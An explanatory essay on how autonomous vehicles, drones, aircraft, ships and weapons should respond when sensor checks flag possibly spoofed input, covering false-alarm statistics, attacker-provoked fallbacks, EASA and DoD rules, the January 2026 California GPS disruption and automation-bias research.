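At one input per second, a single check produces about 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm reduces that to about one every three hours, but nearly 2% of false inputs then get through.

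The figures for two checks hold only if their false alarms are unrelated. Suppose half of each check's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a steel bridge that reflects satellite signals. Both checks then alarm together on about 5,000 genuine inputs in a million instead of 100, and only about 2% of the double alarms are real. Repeated alarms from one check can be related too, because whatever caused the first may cause the next.

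An attacker who wants the drone to discard correct data can create a shared cause on purpose. Suppose the attacker disturbs 1 genuine input in 1,000 just enough to trigger both checks, without changing the position the drone computes. This adds about 1,000 double alarms per million inputs, and the share of double alarms in which the input is false falls from a half to about 8%.

The share of inputs that are false also varies from place to place. Where 1 input in 10 is false, a single alarm is correct 92% of the time. EASA publishes a list of the flight regions where jamming or spoofing affects aircraft. A system could load such a list before departure and act on weaker evidence in those regions.

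Let p be the probability that the input is false, L the harm from acting on a false input, and C the cost of falling back when the input was genuine. If the fallback prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

p·L > (1 − p)·C

After one alarm in the example, L has to be about 101 times as large as C. After a double alarm, L only has to be slightly larger than C. If the fallback is to take another photograph, C is close to zero, so the drone can do it after every alarm.

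When a check reaches no result, the odds that the input is false stay the same only if genuine and false inputs are equally likely to produce no result. Suppose a comparison with mobile phone masts is unavailable for 5% of genuine satellite navigation positions, but for 50% of false ones because spoofers often jam the masts as well. A missing comparison then multiplies the odds that the position is false by ten.

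### What each response costs

| Response | Cost if the input was genuine | What an attacker gains by provoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | A correct reading is lost | The system ignores a real object or its true position |
| Lower the input's weight | The estimate becomes less accurate | A false source has more influence |
| Switch to another source | The backup may be less accurate or get worse with time | The system relies on a source the attacker has prepared |
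| Slow down or stop | Delay, and sometimes danger from other traffic | The vehicle stops where the attacker wants it |
| Ask a person | Time and attention | The reviewer is overloaded, or learns to dismiss alarms |

Rejecting one satellite position does little harm if another arrives a second later, but rejecting an obstacle is more dangerous because it may be real. When a lidar detection is suspect, a car should therefore keep the object on its map as a possible obstacle until another sensor has checked the spot.

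Lowering an input's weight delays the damage but may not prevent it. If the drone gives a satellite position a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, a false position 100 metres away moves its estimate by 10 metres instead of 50. After ten measurements of the same false position at the lower weight, the error is 65 metres if no other source corrects the estimate.

Switching to a backup source helps only if the backup does not depend on the first source. An EASA bulletin recommends that airlines make sure an aircraft's backups for satellite navigation work before it flies into a known affected area. If one of those backups is out of order, its replacement must not rely on satellite signals. The bulletin allows an exception for one flight to a place where the backup can be repaired.

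Stopping is easy to exploit because an attacker can trigger it without having to produce a particular false reading. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars correctly treated the cones as abnormal, but their safe response was to stop, which was what the protesters wanted. Similarly, an attacker could easily keep a patrol drone in place until its battery ran low if the drone hovered whenever its position was in doubt.

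False alarms can exhaust reviewers, as decoys can. At two minutes each, 36 false alarms an hour already take 72 minutes to review. An attacker can trigger more until the operator raises the threshold or switches the check off, and then send the false input that the check would have caught.

Attackers have less reason to set off alarms if they gain little from the system's response. When two sources disagree, a drone can rely less on one without relying more on the other. It can also fly away from the area on its inertial sensors instead of hovering. A designer can test a fallback by working out what would happen if an attacker kept the alarm on all day.

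### The safe default for a car and an airliner

A car can usually stop within seconds. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes about five seconds and 32 metres from 50 km/h, and 11 seconds and 185 metres from 120 km/h. A car that stops from the higher speed may be left standing in a motorway lane with traffic approaching from behind. Slowing down is therefore a good first response, but the best place to stop may be some distance ahead.

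When a problem arises, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it can begin at once after a severe failure. The rule does not require the car to determine whether a fault or an attacker caused the problem.

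An airliner has to keep flying even when its satellite navigation is unreliable, so its crew needs another way to navigate. EASA asks authorities to keep ground-based radio beacons and landing systems working, and asks airlines to plan fuel for longer approaches and holding. Controllers can direct an aircraft by radio where radar or another independent source is available, but they should first confirm that the source is valid, because interference with satellite signals can also disturb equipment on the ground.

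Obeying a terrain warning is normally the safe default, but it can become dangerous when the warning is false. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and issues a "pull up" command if it predicts a collision. Crews learn to obey immediately because a real warning may leave them only seconds to react. A false satellite position can trigger this command when no ground is near. In July 2024, EASA reported that some pilots had reacted to false warnings with steep, uncoordinated climbs.

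Such a climb can take the aircraft across another aircraft's path. The July 2026 bulletin adds that a pull-up warning has priority over traffic alerts, so a false warning may override a genuine alert about a nearby aircraft.

Ignoring every pull-up warning in a spoofed region would be worse, because some may be real. At a cruising height of 11 kilometres, the pressure altimeter, which does not use satellite signals, shows that the aircraft is above every mountain on Earth. On an approach through cloud near high ground, the same warning is much more likely to be real and the crew has less time to check it. The response should therefore depend on the phase of flight as well as the region. EASA's recommendations, which are not mandatory, refer crews to the manufacturer's instructions for their type of aircraft.

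### Rules for weapons

Holding fire is usually the safer default for a weapon because nobody can take back a shot. The exception is a weapon that protects people from an incoming attack, because waiting can also get people killed. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado believed they faced that risk.

The main American rule for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action, while semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected. Both must complete an engagement within limits on time, area and other factors that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

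The directive's requirement is close to a "stop or ask" rule for failed input checks, but not the same. It should apply when a weapon's satellite position is in doubt, because the weapon cannot confirm that it is still inside its permitted area. It is less clear whether the requirement applies when the weapon is in the right place but a camera image is in doubt. The directive does not set a confidence level below which the weapon must stop, and it does not prescribe particular input checks.

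The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Weapons that use AI must be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. But risk must be reduced only to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the definition explicitly rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. If a weapon held fire at every alarm, an opponent could easily keep it from firing by provoking alarms continuously.

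The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the patrol drone if the drone only follows boats, even though a false track could later influence a decision to fire.

The policy may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank analysis, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Pentagon's list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version in August, and it is unclear whether the update has since appeared. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against a revision that shortened testing, reduced safeguards or limited human judgment.

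Other governments also rely on general wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 American directive did not define its phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". None of these phrases specifies how many seconds an operator needs, or which evidence the operator has to see, after a sensor check fails.

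### The GPS disruption off California

Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach radioed the port's traffic service to report that their GPS had failed. Haley and Goward (*GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, 2026) reconstructed the event from AIS tracks, aircraft broadcasts and fixed reference stations on land. The interference affected an area more than 100 miles across for about an hour, but the largest jumps in position lasted only minutes. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and a tanker's exceeded 30.

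A rule that flags speeds above 60 knots would have caught the container ship but not the tanker. Ships, aircraft and land stations recorded anomalies in the same hour, so a fault in one ship's receiver was unlikely to be the cause, but this did not show that an attacker was responsible. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward consider a planned test at the Point Mugu sea range the most likely source, though the data do not make this certain.

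The US Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of such tests, but many crews may not have known about it. A navigation system with the schedule loaded could have predicted GPS trouble that night. The immediate response to either a test or an attack would have been to navigate without GPS. The cause matters more for later steps, such as warning other ships or looking for a hostile transmitter.

Every affected ship reached port safely, but the weather was clear, so the incident was an easy test of the backups. At least one ship stopped sending AIS messages for nearly an hour, probably because it had no valid position, while others broadcast false positions. Stopping transmission avoids spreading an error but makes the ship harder for others to detect. AIS has codes for marking a position as unavailable or as estimated by the crew, so a ship can keep broadcasting its identity without presenting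 an uncertain position as exact.

### Whether operators notice

Asking a person helps only if that person examines the evidence. Georgia Tech researchers interviewed 20 people who had worked aboard US Navy and Coast Guard vessels (Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues, 2026, *Batten the Hatches*). Sixteen of them also said how they would respond to three scenarios, including GPS spoofing in clear weather.

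All but one of the 16 respondents put safe navigation first, typically by slowing down or heading for open water. Twelve said they would switch to backups, and ten would prepare the anchor in case they lost control completely. Most would treat the affected system as unusable and investigate later. This follows traditional seamanship, in which a crew whose instruments disagree assumes its navigation is degraded until it has reason to trust it again.

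The plan works well once someone notices a problem. However, 18 of the 20 said they would recognise a cyberattack by obvious failures, while only six emphasised formal cross-checks between instruments. A GPS receiver that shows a plausible false position produces no obvious failure. Raymaker warns in *Understanding Cybersecurity on a Ship* (Hale, 2026) that by the time a crew notices, a large ship may be unable to turn or stop before it runs aground.

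Crews may also misjudge the cause. "I'd assume it was anything but cyber at first," one participant told Von Brock and colleagues. Ten of the 16 participants said they would restart the affected system, which can erase evidence of an attack. The group was small, consisted mostly of Coast Guard officers recruited through professional contacts, and answered hypothetical questions, so the results do not show how often crews would miss a real attack.

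Experiments with automated advice suggest that people often defer to a machine even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the gauges were correct.

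Professional training may not remove the problem seen in students. In a related simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1998), airline pilots shut down an engine after receiving a false automated fire warning, even though the other instruments did not support it.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to targeting. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a simulated drone's missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. Participants changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They had already made their own judgment, so asking operators to decide first does not reliably protect them from bad advice.

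The participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. An operator who can look again at the camera image, the radar echo and the broadcast position has more evidence to judge by. A request for help should therefore show which sources disagree and by how much, and give the operator a way to obtain new evidence. If it only displays "target 87% likely, confirm?", the operator has little basis for disagreeing.

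### When to trust a source again

A source may look normal again before it is safe to use. EASA warns that aircraft can show misleading positions after leaving the area of interference, including during the approach to landing, and that some cannot use satellite navigation for the rest of the flight. A joint plan by EASA and the airline association IATA calls for equipment that recovers quickly and reliably after interference, according to African Pilot's *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risks of GNSS interference*.

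Passing the same check many times is weak evidence that a signal has recovered. Suppose a false signal and a genuine one are equally likely after an interruption. Genuine signals pass the check 99% of the time, and an adaptive attacker's signals pass 90% of the time. After ten passes, the chance that the signal is false is still 28%, even if the results are independent. One radar fix on a charted lighthouse may be stronger evidence, because spoofing satellite signals does not change the lighthouse's position.

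A system is especially vulnerable when a lost source returns. After a minute on inertial sensors with an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², the drone's position estimate may be off by 18 metres, so an attacker who has jammed the receiver for that long can send a false position within that margin. The drone should check the returning position against a landmark or another outside source, and give it little weight until the two have agreed for some time.

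The drone also has to remove the effects of false data it accepted before the alarm. Its filter may have used false positions to adjust its estimates of speed and sensor error, so correcting the position alone is not enough. If the drone keeps raw readings and saved copies of its estimates, it can return to a copy from before the attack probably began and recalculate without the suspect source. If the false positions drifted slowly before the alarm, a copy from the moment of the alarm would already contain the resulting errors.

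### What to log

To support that recalculation and a later investigation, the system should record the raw input as well as the result of the check. It should also record the score, the threshold, the software version, what the other sources reported and how the system responded. If a person made the decision, the log should include what was on their screen. Timestamps should come from a clock that the suspected spoofer cannot change, and the system should copy the log elsewhere before anyone restarts the system.

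EASA asks crews to report suspected spoofing promptly to air traffic services, and asks airlines to search recorded flight data for events that nobody reported. Reports from several aircraft can show that one transmitter affected them all. If alarms cluster at one place but the raw data contain no false position, someone may be triggering the alarms deliberately.

The system should also keep a random sample of inputs that passed. Investigators can use it to look for attacks that the check missed, and engineers need genuine inputs to measure the false alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent genuine inputs with no alarms.
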